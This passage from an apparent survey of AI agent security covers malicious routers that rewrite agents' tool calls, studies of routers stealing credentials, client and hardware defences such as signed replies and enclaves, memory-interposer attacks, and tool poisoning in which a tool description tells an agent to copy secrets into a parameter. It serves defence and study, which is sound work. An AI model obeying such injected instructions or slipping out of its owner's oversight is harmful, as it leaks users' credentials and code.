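Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewriting the Response Path* that this arrangement gives routers more power than customers intend. A customer who lets a router read the traffic has not agreed to let it change the traffic, but nothing in the agent or the provider's interface stops it from doing so. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, they found 25 for which a custom address makes sense, and 23 of those (92 per cent) let the user supply a key or an address. The paper's abstract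 gives roughly 88 per cent and describes it as the share of agents that use this configuration, but the survey shows how many products allow a router, not how many people use one.

Suppose the model in the running example replies with a correct command to install a date library, and the router changes the library's name before passing the reply on. Training the model to resist prompt injections, which work by changing the model's decisions, doesn't help here because the router altered the reply after the provider sent it. (A router can also carry out a prompt injection by editing the request.) The next request will contain the forged command as part of the conversation, so the model might notice that something is wrong. But that request also passes through the router, which could put the original command back.

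Luo and colleagues compared the two attacks on ASB, a benchmark for general agents. Rewriting one field of the reply misdirected the agent on 89.1 per cent of tasks, while the agent still completed the user's own task. Prompt injection misdirected it on 42.6 per cent.

In another attack, on code repair, the router changes one edit in the model's reply so that the resulting patch works but contains a security flaw. It then sends the altered draft back to the same model, which rewrites the surrounding explanation to fit. On real bug fixes from Django, a web framework, the patch passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check in 69.0 per cent of cases. On APPS, a set of programming problems, 99.7 per cent of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the flaw. That high rate is not very surprising, because the APPS tests check what a program does and the attacker chooses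 a flaw that leaves this unchanged. Still, it shows that passing tests are very weak evidence that nobody has altered the code.

The model itself writes the altered explanation, so a statistical check of the writing style finds nothing odd. If the router uses the customer's own API key for the extra call, the tokens should appear on the customer's bill, but someone who buys access from a reseller may never see the provider's bill.

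### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, posted in April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues measured how often routers do such things. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley's summary, which is based on the paper's full text, the researchers opened an account on each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it. The agent worked in a sandbox on tasks that required shell commands, package installations and file changes. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent sorted the suspicious cases into benign, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had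 rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled.

They also let planted secrets pass through the routers, including canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to a wallet with a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They counted a router as having used an AWS canary if the credential later produced activity on AWS.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
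|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A short test of either router would probably have found nothing.

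Other papers cite these results differently. Luo and colleagues report 17 routers that accessed planted credentials, while *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports 18 that abuse credentials in transit. The 18 appears to be the 17 AWS cases plus the wallet case. Liu and colleagues list the two separately and don't say whether the router that emptied the wallet was also one of the 17, so there could be 17 or 18 distinct routers.

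The percentages shouldn't be applied to routers in general. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for much of the free group. The study didn't test enterprise or invitation-only services, OpenRouter, or LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router that companies run themselves. The paid group is also too small to compare with the free group. Even in a random sample, one case in 28 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 per cent. If paid routers used stolen credentials as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still show no case about 30 per cent of the time.

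Within the sample, the counts are probably too low. A router may have triggers that the tests never set off, and one that stores credentials for later use looks identical to an honest one. Some routers may also be wrongly blamed, since a router can pass on an alteration made by another router further along the chain. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* quotes the researchers as saying the threat is "not a purely hypothetical" one. The study establishes this and gives good reason not to send an agent's traffic through a router from an anonymous seller.

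### Leaked keys and decoy routers

A router operator can expose its customers without being malicious. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys. According to Crosley, they posted it on Chinese forums and in chat groups where router operators gather. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see the traffic of more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had taken the key.

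They also set up decoy routers with weak passwords or known flaws, spread over 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, and after a while other people's routing chains began to include them. They processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 different projects or machines. The users of those sessions had presumably signed up with some other service and had no way of knowing where their traffic went next.

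In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent was executing every tool call without asking for approval, so no one had a chance to stop an altered command before it ran. An attacker in the researchers' position could have inserted a plain malicious command, with no trigger or disguise. The 440 sessions aren't a random sample of Codex users, and people who look for cheap access may also be less careful about approvals.

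### Three defences on the client's side

Liu and colleagues built a research proxy that carries out all four kinds of attack they define: plain code injection, swapping a package name in an install command, injection that waits for a trigger, and silent copying of secrets. They ran it against four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex, none of which checked whether a reply was the one the provider had sent. The altered calls arrived in valid form in 100 per cent of the plain injections and 99.6 per cent of the package swaps. These figures measure only delivery, and a permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped the command.

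They then used the proxy to test three defences that a customer can install without help from the provider. Crosley reports the results:

| Defence | Plain injection | Swapped package | Injection with a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | None |

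The policy gate refuses any shell command that downloads from a domain, or installs a package, that isn't on an approved list. It did very well on these samples, which the researchers generated by script, but it failed every time when they simulated an attacker who knew about the gate. Such an attacker can put the harmful code on an approved domain, or leave a script on the machine that an innocent-looking command runs later. The gate needs the package list as well as the domain list. Crosley notes that one section of the paper describes a gate that checks only domains, and such a gate would let a swapped package through because the bad package comes from the same trusted registry as the good one.

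Anomaly screening scores each tool call on how suspicious it looks. It can't compare the call with the original, so a router can evade it by making its changes look normal. At a 6.7 per cent false-alarm rate, a developer would get a false alarm on about one in 15 harmless commands. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the screen caught 43.5 per cent of plain injections and essentially none of the package swaps.

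The transparency log keeps each request and reply, along with a hash of the reply and details of the connection. After an incident, the company can use the log to work out which sessions went through the router and which credentials it needs to replace, though the log doesn't prevent attacks. Because the log contains replies only as they arrived, the company would also need the provider's copy to prove that the router altered one.

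None of the three defenses can stop a router from copying secrets, because the request already contains them when it arrives. To reduce the risk from theft, a company can only keep credentials out of the context or use ones that have few permissions and expire quickly.

### What altered replies do to coding agents

Liu and colleagues followed the altered call only as far as the client. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) tests whether coding agents then execute it. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, planting bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They recorded agents working on three real repository tasks, then replayed the model's side of each recording with one malicious call inserted at a random step. Testing every call on every task gave 1,200 runs per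 configuration.

The router could insert a malicious call at four levels of subtlety. It could replace the whole reply, append the call to the reply, or add the call and rewrite the explanation to match. The subtlest method regenerated the reply word by word, blending the model's normal output with the output the model gave when told to include the call.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level in their most permissive modes, and none in the more restrictive modes that the study tried. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model. The calls that the router inserted never went through the model, so the harness executed them. Some modes ask a model to review risky actions, but the review request travels through the same router.

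The study measured automated behaviour, so it left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person confirms actions. Its results therefore don't show whether human approval would help. In one run, an agent that was supposed to be fixing a false warning in a code checker executed, at its fourth step, a command to download and run a script from an unknown site. A careful developer might well have refused to approve that command.

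The developer might otherwise notice very little. With Claude Code and four different models, the agent's completion rate on its real task fell by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points. The study used only three tasks and ran each combination once, so the exact differences are unreliable, but the attack clearly didn't ruin the agent's work.

The study also tested two added defences on Claude Code. One, a list of approved domains and packages, stopped between 30.8 and 44.1 per cent of the malicious calls. Liu and colleagues measured 100 per cent, probably because they tested their gate only on the two kinds of attack that such a list can recognize. In the July study, 123 of the 400 calls write or edit a file, and a logic bug planted that way needs neither a download nor a new package for the list to catch. Between 30 and 44 per cent of everything the list blocked was harmless.

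A second model that reviewed the calls did somewhat better, stopping between 39.1 and 64.4 per cent of attacks, depending on the reviewer and the subtlety of the attack. As a reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped 64.4 per cent of the crudest attacks and 39.8 per cent of the most elaborate. The reviewers never examined calls that edited an existing file. They also had a direct connection to their provider. Many router customers lack one, since avoiding regional restrictions is one reason to use a router.

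### Signed replies and self-hosted routers

Liu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both conclude that the provider should sign its replies, as mail servers sign messages, so that the recipient can detect changes made on the way. Luo and colleagues built a version that signs only the parts of a reply that lead to actions, because honest routers reformat messages and a signature over the whole reply would fail too often. A small program next to the agent verifies the signature before anything runs. It treats a missing signature as a failure, so a router can't avoid the check by removing the signature. The program also signs outgoing requests. In tests on a widely used open-source router, the scheme rejected every altered reply and no legitimate ones, and it added 0.0167 per cent to the response time.

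That fix takes little effort, but customers can't adopt it on their own. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signs its tool calls. Signing also leaves the secrets in a request readable unless the customer encrypts them separately. The program that verifies signatures has to run on a machine the customer can trust, since a hostile host could skip the verification.

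A company can avoid outside routers by connecting directly to the provider or by running its own router. Its own router still holds all the provider keys in one place and has to be kept secure. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, disclosed in August 2026, that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider credentials to an address the user chose. Earlier that year, attackers had published malicious versions of the LiteLLM package. For companies that need someone else's router, Xie and colleagues propose one that handles plain text only inside attested hardware, so the operator can't read or change the traffic.

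## Running agents inside attested hardware

Cloud providers now rent out machines whose processors offer a counterpart to the sealed computer that Wilhelm and colleagues proposed. This counterpart, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, is a region of memory that the processor isolates so that the machine's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or change it. The company in the running example could run its harness in an enclave to keep the repository token from the cloud provider, even though the provider owns the machine and decides when it runs.

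Before handing over the token, the company needs to verify that its harness is in such a region and that nobody has altered it. It does this through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of which code it has loaded and the company checks that statement.

### From loading the code to releasing the token

The procedure has six steps.

1. The cloud provider loads the company's image into protected memory. The image contains the harness and everything the harness needs to run, but no secrets, because the provider can still read it at this point.
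2. The processor measures the image, meaning that it computes a cryptographic hash of exactly what it has loaded. A single altered byte gives a different hash.
3. The company sends a fresh random number. The harness generates a key pair for an encrypted connection and asks the processor for a signed statement containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the new public key. The processor signs with an attestation key that the host's software cannot read, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer.
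4. On its own machine, the company verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent. It also makes sure that debugging mode, which can open the protected region to inspection, is off.
5. The company checks that its encrypted connection ends at the public key in the statement. Without this check, the host could pass along a genuine statement from a genuine harness while answering the connection itself.
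6. The company sends the token over that connection.

Yee showed that a host can skip any check a program makes on the host's own machine. Here the company runs the check on a machine it controls and sends the token only after the check succeeds. The host can still load a harness with its safeguards removed, but the processor will then report a different measurement and the company won't send the token. To cheat, the host would need an attestation key to sign a false measurement.

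The company must also know which measurement to expect. For its own harness, it can compute the value when it builds the image. For someone else's code, it needs the source and a reproducible build, which produces the same bytes from the same source every time, so anyone can recompute the hash. Xie and colleagues point out that the program that checks attestations is part of the trusted computing base, just like the code inside the enclave. If that program accepts any measurement signed by a genuine processor, the host can load any code and still pass the check.

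### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, reports that Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. The company can move its existing harness into such a confidential virtual machine with little rewriting. But the trusted computing base then includes the operating system inside the virtual machine and any installed package with enough privilege to read the token.

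These technologies protect memory attached to the main processor. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory that a hypervisor can normally reach. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that protects this memory too. The virtual machine first checks an attestation from the GPU of its identity, its firmware and whether confidential mode is available. The two then agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU rejects commands from the host that arrive outside this channel.

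In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders that Forough and colleagues cite, 18 per cent of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were piloting or testing it.

The host can still pause the machine or switch it off. It also supplies the disk, so it can restore an old memory file, as in the rollback test by Jin and colleagues, unless the software inside the protected region keeps a record that the host can't roll back. Anything the agent sends to an outside tool or model provider leaves the protected region.

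### Omega's three privilege levels

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe Omega, which runs many agents and their language model inside one confidential virtual machine. They grouped the agents because a separate confidential machine for each one took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only around 500 such machines on one host. Omega starts an agent in about a tenth of a second.

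Packing creates a new problem, because a confidential virtual machine normally has no internal walls of the kind Omega needs. A hijacked agent could attack the agent beside it or the software that supervises both. Omega's design therefore uses a feature of AMD processors that divides one virtual machine into privilege levels:

- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small monitor that measures the rest of the software as it starts and sets the memory permissions of the other levels.
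- Level 1 contains the platform that controls storage, the network and the GPU, together with an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the service that runs the model.

The processor stops code at level 2 from accessing the memory of the levels above it. Within level 2, the platform gives each agent its own address space and no direct access to the disk or the network. If the line in ticket 214 hijacked a coding agent on Omega, the agent could ask the orchestrator to send the repository token to a stranger, but it couldn't open the connection itself or rewrite the orchestrator's rules.

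Omega also guards against rollback. It encrypts each entry in an agent's long-term memory and attaches a number from a trusted counter that only goes up. If the host restores an older copy of the memory, the platform detects that the numbers are out of date.

### Attesting only what has changed

Hashing a language model is slow because the model is large. If Omega measured everything again for every request, users would spend much of their time waiting for attestations. Omega's differential attestation protocol therefore measures the stable parts once and afterwards only what is new.

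At startup, the hardware measures the monitor. The monitor loads and measures the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. Startup stops if any measurement differs from the expected value. Otherwise, the platform then checks the GPU's attestation.

Each user attests the platform once. The user sends a random number, and Omega obtains a hardware-signed report that includes the number, a hash of the GPU's attestation and a hash of a fresh public key. After the user verifies the report, the two sides agree on a shared key that encrypts all later requests.

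When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model, data and policy and keeps the results in protected memory. For each request, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these measurements with the stored ones. The user can see from the final report which model and rules produced the answer. The report would change if the host swapped in a cheaper model, which is one of the hardest substitutions for an owner to notice on an ordinary machine.

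Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the input and output of a request added about 0.2 seconds. An initial delay of about 25 seconds matters little for an agent that works for an afternoon, and caching removes most of the delay for short-lived agents.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the answer and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's attestations are sound. It covers only the protocol's design, so a bug in Omega's code could still break the guarantee.

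### Policies, logs and running costs

Attestation verifies which code is running, and Omega adds a policy that limits what that code may do. The policy is a set of logical conditions on an agent's messages to tools and other agents. It can name permitted destinations and functions, restrict arguments, cap the number of calls or require the user's approval. When the agent requests an action, the orchestrator checks the message against these conditions, and the agent cannot interfere with the check. The orchestrator then either forwards the message or returns an error that the agent can read and respond to.

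The orchestrator records launches, model calls, tool calls and policy decisions in an append-only log whose format reveals later changes. Omega returns the relevant part of the log with each answer, and the user can combine it with the attestation to confirm that a genuine instance wrote it. This gives the agent's owner better evidence than the logs on an ordinary rented machine, which the host can edit.

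Bodea and colleagues ran agents with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Turns took on average 7 per cent longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36 per cent longer than with containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one operating system. Omega was 5 to 20 per cent faster than running each agent in its own confidential machine. Bodea and colleagues claim in the introduction that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments, which is roughly fair for virtual machines but not for containers.

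These figures leave out the time spent computing measurements. The prototype also ran without its privilege-level isolation and without measured startup. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between privilege levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and multiplied by the number of switches an agent would make, which gave an overhead of at most 0.03 per cent. The estimate is reasonable, and the complete system probably wouldn't be much slower. The missing isolation matters more for security than for speed, because the separation between a hijacked agent and its supervisor is the central feature of the design and the experiments didn't test it.

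With the GPU in confidential mode, throughput differed by less than 3 per cent, but the wait for the first word of a reply rose from about 23 milliseconds on an ordinary virtual machine to 31. The test sent only one request per second, so the throughput result is weak evidence of how a busy server would perform.

### The policy tests

For the policy tests, the researchers adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks through the Model Context Protocol. They wrote five kinds of attack, each with 20 user requests, and ran them ten times on GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent's context contained a malicious instruction from the start. The original benchmark used a language model to judge whether an attack had succeeded, but this proved unreliable, so the researchers had the mock tools record any misuse instead.

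| Attack | What the injected text asks for | Success without policy | Success with policy | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email the user's API keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% | Lists of permitted files and recipients |
| Repeated tool calls | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% | A cap on the number of purchases |
| Forbidden resource | Read a file that the agent's instructions rule out | 100% | 0% | A list of permitted files |
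| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% | No tool is available unless the policy names it |
| Disrupted execution | Add 1,000 dollars to a 125-dollar transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses | A request for the user's approval |

The researchers wrote each policy knowing the attack, so the zeros show that the orchestrator enforces its rules, but not that a company would write the right ones. A limit of one purchase works when the user wants one guitar, but a coding agent may have good reason to edit forty files. A policy for the running example could restrict pushes to one branch, which would keep the token safe from the stranger in ticket 214. Detecting a subtle backdoor in code that the agent pushes to the permitted branch would be much harder.

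The last row depends on whether people check what they approve, and the experiment had no human participants. Someone who has just requested a transfer expects an approval prompt and may well not notice that the amount has changed from $125 to $1,125.

Blocking an attack also didn't restore the agent's normal work. The researchers counted how often each model made the correct tool call for the user's request:

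| Model | Clean context | Injected text, no policy | Injected text, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helps a little because the error message gives the model a chance to correct itself. But an attacker who could steal nothing would still have spoiled about a fifth of the tasks for the strongest model and nearly three quarters for the weakest. No test combined the policy with a clean context, so it is unclear how often the rules would interfere with legitimate work. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the time a model call takes.

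Omega does not try to stop physical attacks, denial of service or side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or memory access patterns. It also requires the model to run inside the protected machine. A company that wants to use a proprietary model would need the model's provider to install it there. Otherwise, the company's prompts must leave the machine, often through a router.

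### AEGIS, a router that cannot read its traffic

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, published in June 2026, for this case. An ordinary router needs plain text only to receive requests and pass them on. It can choose an account, count tokens and send bills without reading the conversation. AEGIS puts the receiving and forwarding in an enclave and leaves the rest on the operator's own machine.

A request goes through as follows:

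1. A small program next to the agent, called a sidecar, attests the enclave and compares its measurement with one the customer has approved. It sends nothing until the check succeeds.
2. The enclave decrypts the request and passes the customer's router key to the operator's software, without the conversation.
3. The operator's software picks a provider and an account and returns the account's credential. It can select only from destinations on a fixed list inside the enclave, and it has no way to supply an address.
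4. The enclave removes the customer's router key, attaches the provider's credential and forwards the request body unchanged.
5. The reply comes back through the enclave, also unchanged, and the operator's software receives a report of the tokens used.

AEGIS lets customers verify the gateway before they send a request. Xie and colleagues compare it with existing attested gateways that customers can verify only after sending a request, when a dishonest operator would already have any secrets in it.

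When replayed, the four attacks that Liu and colleagues had defined for malicious routers all succeeded against a plain router and failed against AEGIS. Because the operator can't decrypt the text, it can't rewrite a command or pick out a password, so a trigger has no attack to set off.

The operator still sees the customer's router key, the provider and account, the size and timing of each message, the number of tokens and whether the request succeeded. Providers usually send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it, and the size of each encrypted piece reveals the length of the text inside. Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructed replies from these lengths. They add that a router operator is unusually well placed to do this, because it sees every connection and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to hide their sizes, so an operator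 could perhaps recover parts of the model's replies.

The code that handles plain text is 851 lines long. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative. Short code is easier to audit, and Xie and colleagues tested this by planting ten faults in a small sample. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on a clean version. The result is encouraging for a first test, but a dishonest author would hide a backdoor more carefully. Customers also have to trust the enclave toolkit, the base image and the compiler, which are not counted in the 851 lines.

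AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Coding agents resend their whole context at every step, so their delays will often be nearer the larger figures. Even those are small compared with a model call that takes a second or more.

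AEGIS assumes that the provider and the model are honest. If the model follows an instruction in ticket 214 and replies with a harmful command, AEGIS delivers that command unchanged. The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon, which both operates the machines and signs the attestations, so a customer has to trust Amazon instead of the router's operator. The sidecar, like the program that verifies signed replies, has to run where the cloud provider can't reach it.

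### AgenTEE on personal devices

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) applies the same hardware ideas to an agent on a phone or other personal device. The secrets in its threat model belong mainly to companies. One firm supplies the agent's code and system prompt, another the model, and others the applications that the agent uses. These firms don't trust one another or the operating system on the user's device, so they treat that device as the hostile host.

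AgenTEE puts each component in its own confidential virtual machine, using a recent extension of Arm's processor design. Each machine starts from a public image that contains no secrets. The component's owner attests the machine remotely, then sends the model weights or private code over an encrypted connection. The machines also attest one another and exchange messages through shared memory that the phone's operating system can't read.

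AgenTEE separates the components more sharply than Omega does. An agent that took over its own virtual machine would still be outside the one that holds the model. The software that keeps the machines apart is about 27,000 lines long, and the 300,000-line hypervisor is outside the trusted computing base. But AgenTEE has no counterpart to Omega's policy checks, so a hijacked agent could misuse any application it has a legitimate connection to.

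The design protects users less than it protects the companies. AgenTEE assumes that users trust their own devices, and an ordinary app on the phone still handles everything they type and read. Malware that takes over the phone's operating system could record the whole conversation.

No commercial hardware supports the Arm extension yet, so the researchers used a prototype on a small development board. Over nine typical queries with each of two small models and two simple agents, the median response time was less than 5.15 per cent longer than with ordinary processes. Responses with ordinary processes took between a minute and a half and nearly eight minutes on this board, which is less powerful than a modern phone. A planned addition to Arm's design would let the protected machines use accelerators such as GPUs. Faster hardware could substantially change both the response time and the share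 of it due to isolation.

### Reading protected memory with a cheap circuit board

Omega, AEGIS and AgenTEE all exclude physical attacks from their threat models. In 2025 researchers published three such attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which showed that this is a significant omission. All three use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM cost 50 to 1,000 dollars.

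The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so an interposer sees only ciphertext. But according to SC Media, Intel and AMD chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes one bit of a secret key to the same place in memory. An attacker who has worked out which ciphertext stands for 0 and which for 1 can then read the key bit by bit without breaking the cipher. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plain text for data with few possible values.

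WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, read memory in this way on Intel servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Battering RAM, by a team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, can both read and alter memory. Its interposer can be switched to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay an earlier version of it (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros.

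TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. It extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines in trusted status, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attack also requires control of the operating system kernel and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A hostile cloud provider already controls the host's kernel, so its only real obstacle is getting to the hardware.

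An attacker with a stolen attestation key can defeat the six-step procedure by running an ordinary program, writing the expected measurement into a statement and signing it with the key. The company's checks all succeed, so the company sends the repository token to a program that the attacker can read. The researchers also used stolen keys to get around Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads on GPUs without a TEE. Omega's prototype relies on both AMD's and Nvidia's technology.

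An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to vouch for software running on another server. A company can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from particular machines, but it would probably need its cloud provider to identify them.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Keysight notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, so TEE.fail falls outside what the vendors promised to protect against. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD used software to fix BadRAM, an earlier attack by its researchers, but argues that Battering RAM exposes a flaw in the underlying hardware design.

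The vendors' position is consistent, but it is a problem for customers who want protection from the cloud provider itself, since the provider's staff can open the servers. Confidential computing still helps against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, and against an employee who can log in to the machines but can't enter the data centre. These threats are probably more common than physical attacks with an interposer, which require someone on site and leave hardware that can be found. Customers still have to rely on contracts and reputation for protection against a dishonest cloud provider.

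### Known code, harmful behaviour

An agent may still do harm even if nobody tampers with the hardware and every attestation is genuine, because attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues write. The measurement doesn't change when the coding agent obeys the stranger's line in ticket 214, and neither does an author's signature on the harness.

Forough and colleagues list other cases. A model poisoned during training will pass attestation and still show the poisoned behavior. An agent with an unsafe goal will also run correctly inside a TEE. An attested tool can return harmful text, as the ticket vendor's server could even if the vendor ran it in an enclave and never altered a ticket. The testing firm could prove which code its agent runs without proving that the agent's verdict is right.

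The measurement is still useful after something has gone wrong. If the company knows that the approved harness and model were running, it can focus on what the agent read and need not investigate whether the host changed the program.

### When the host cannot watch the agent

Hardware that hides an agent from its host also hides the agent if it is hijacked. If a cloud provider suspects that a customer's ordinary virtual machine is attacking other systems, its security team can copy the memory and see what is running. A confidential virtual machine prevents this inspection, whether by the security team or by a dishonest employee. The provider can still see where the traffic goes, how much there is and how heavily the machine is loaded, and it can cut the connection or switch the machine off. That may be enough to catch an agent that scans thousands of addresses. It is unlikely to catch a coding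 agent that pushes a backdoor to its usual repository, since the traffic is encrypted and its volume is normal.

Sealing a router has the same drawback. A company might run its own router partly to check prompts for leaked passwords and replies for dangerous commands, but AEGIS would prevent the machine's operator from seeing either. The operator could put a scanner inside the enclave, which would change the measurement customers see and let them decide whether to accept it. But customers would then have more code to audit, and Xie and colleagues kept the relay simple to avoid that. On a phone with AgenTEE, the device's owner can't inspect the agent.

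Omega handles the conflict by putting the supervisor inside the protected machine with the agent. The agent's owner keeps both secrecy and oversight, because the orchestrator checks each action and the owner receives the log. This design depends heavily on the privilege levels that the prototype lacked. An agent that broke into level 1 could change the rules and write false log entries, and the attestation would still look valid if it covered only the software as it was loaded. The host might otherwise have noticed the tampering, but it would see only encrypted memory.

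An internal supervisor also does little to protect the host from a careless or malicious owner. Before agreeing to run the machine, the host could ask for a separate attestation that an approved monitor is present and will report certain events. The owner and the host would have to agree on those events in advance, and the owner would give up secrecy about each of them.

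## Hostile tools, skills and software packages

An attacker can reach the coding agent without controlling the rented machine or the router, by publishing a useful tool, skill or software package and waiting for the company, or the agent itself, to install it. It then works with the permissions the agent already has. As with a backdoored model, attestation doesn't help if the malicious component was already in the image when the company built it.

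### How a tool's description reaches the model

When an agent connects to a tool server, the server registers each tool by sending its name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists its parameters. The harness puts this text in the context so that the model can choose a tool and fill in the parameters. The model therefore reads text written by the server's vendor before it calls any of that server's tools.

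In tool poisoning, the attacker writes instructions into a tool's description. The ticket vendor could describe a tool that returns tickets by number, then add that the agent must first read the repository's settings file and copy its contents into a "diagnostics" parameter. If the model complies, the secrets in that file reach the vendor's server inside a valid call, and no code on the company's machine is malicious. Chu observes that the agent can't distinguish such a server from an honest one.

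The stranger's line in ticket 214 does nothing until the agent opens that ticket, whereas a tool description is usually in the context from the start. The description can also contain instructions about other tools, so the attack may work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. In the collection by Truong-Le and colleagues, 33 attacks enter through a tool's description or schema and take effect when the agent selects or calls a tool, more than for any other pairing of entry point and trigger they list. For one such attack, they rate a filter built on LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text, as limited protection and a proposed self-correction step as partial protection. The self-correction step may work only after the agent has already acted.

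A tool can also change after the company has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. The vendor can replace a harmless description with a poisoned one, or leave the description alone and change what the server does with each call. The ticket server runs on the vendor's machines, so the company installs no update and has no local copy to compare.

In an impersonation attack, a hostile tool takes the place of a trusted one. The model picks tools largely by reading about them, so an attacker can copy the trusted tool's name and description or make their own tool sound like a better fit. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolTweak, an attack that adjusts a tool's name and schema so that agents choose it more often. The hostile tool receives whatever the agent meant to send to the trusted one. It could then pass the call on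 and return the genuine answer, and the developer would see a successful task.

### A tool server that only watches

A server operator can learn a good deal while carrying out every request correctly. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an operator could infer a user's purpose from the server's own records. The operator sees only the tool's documentation, the arguments of each call and the results, all of which the server needs to function. The operator never sees the user's request to the agent.

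IntentMiner gives the records to a language model one call at a time:

1. From the tool's name and description, the model guesses the general purpose of the call.
2. From the arguments, it adds particulars such as places and people.
3. From the result, it checks and corrects the guess. A call containing the code "BR" might refer to several things, but if the tool returns "Portuguese", the user is probably asking about Brazil.
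4. After the last call, the model combines its guesses into one statement of what the user wanted.

Some calls disclose private information directly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks a recipe tool for heart-healthy meals and includes the user's blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar levels.

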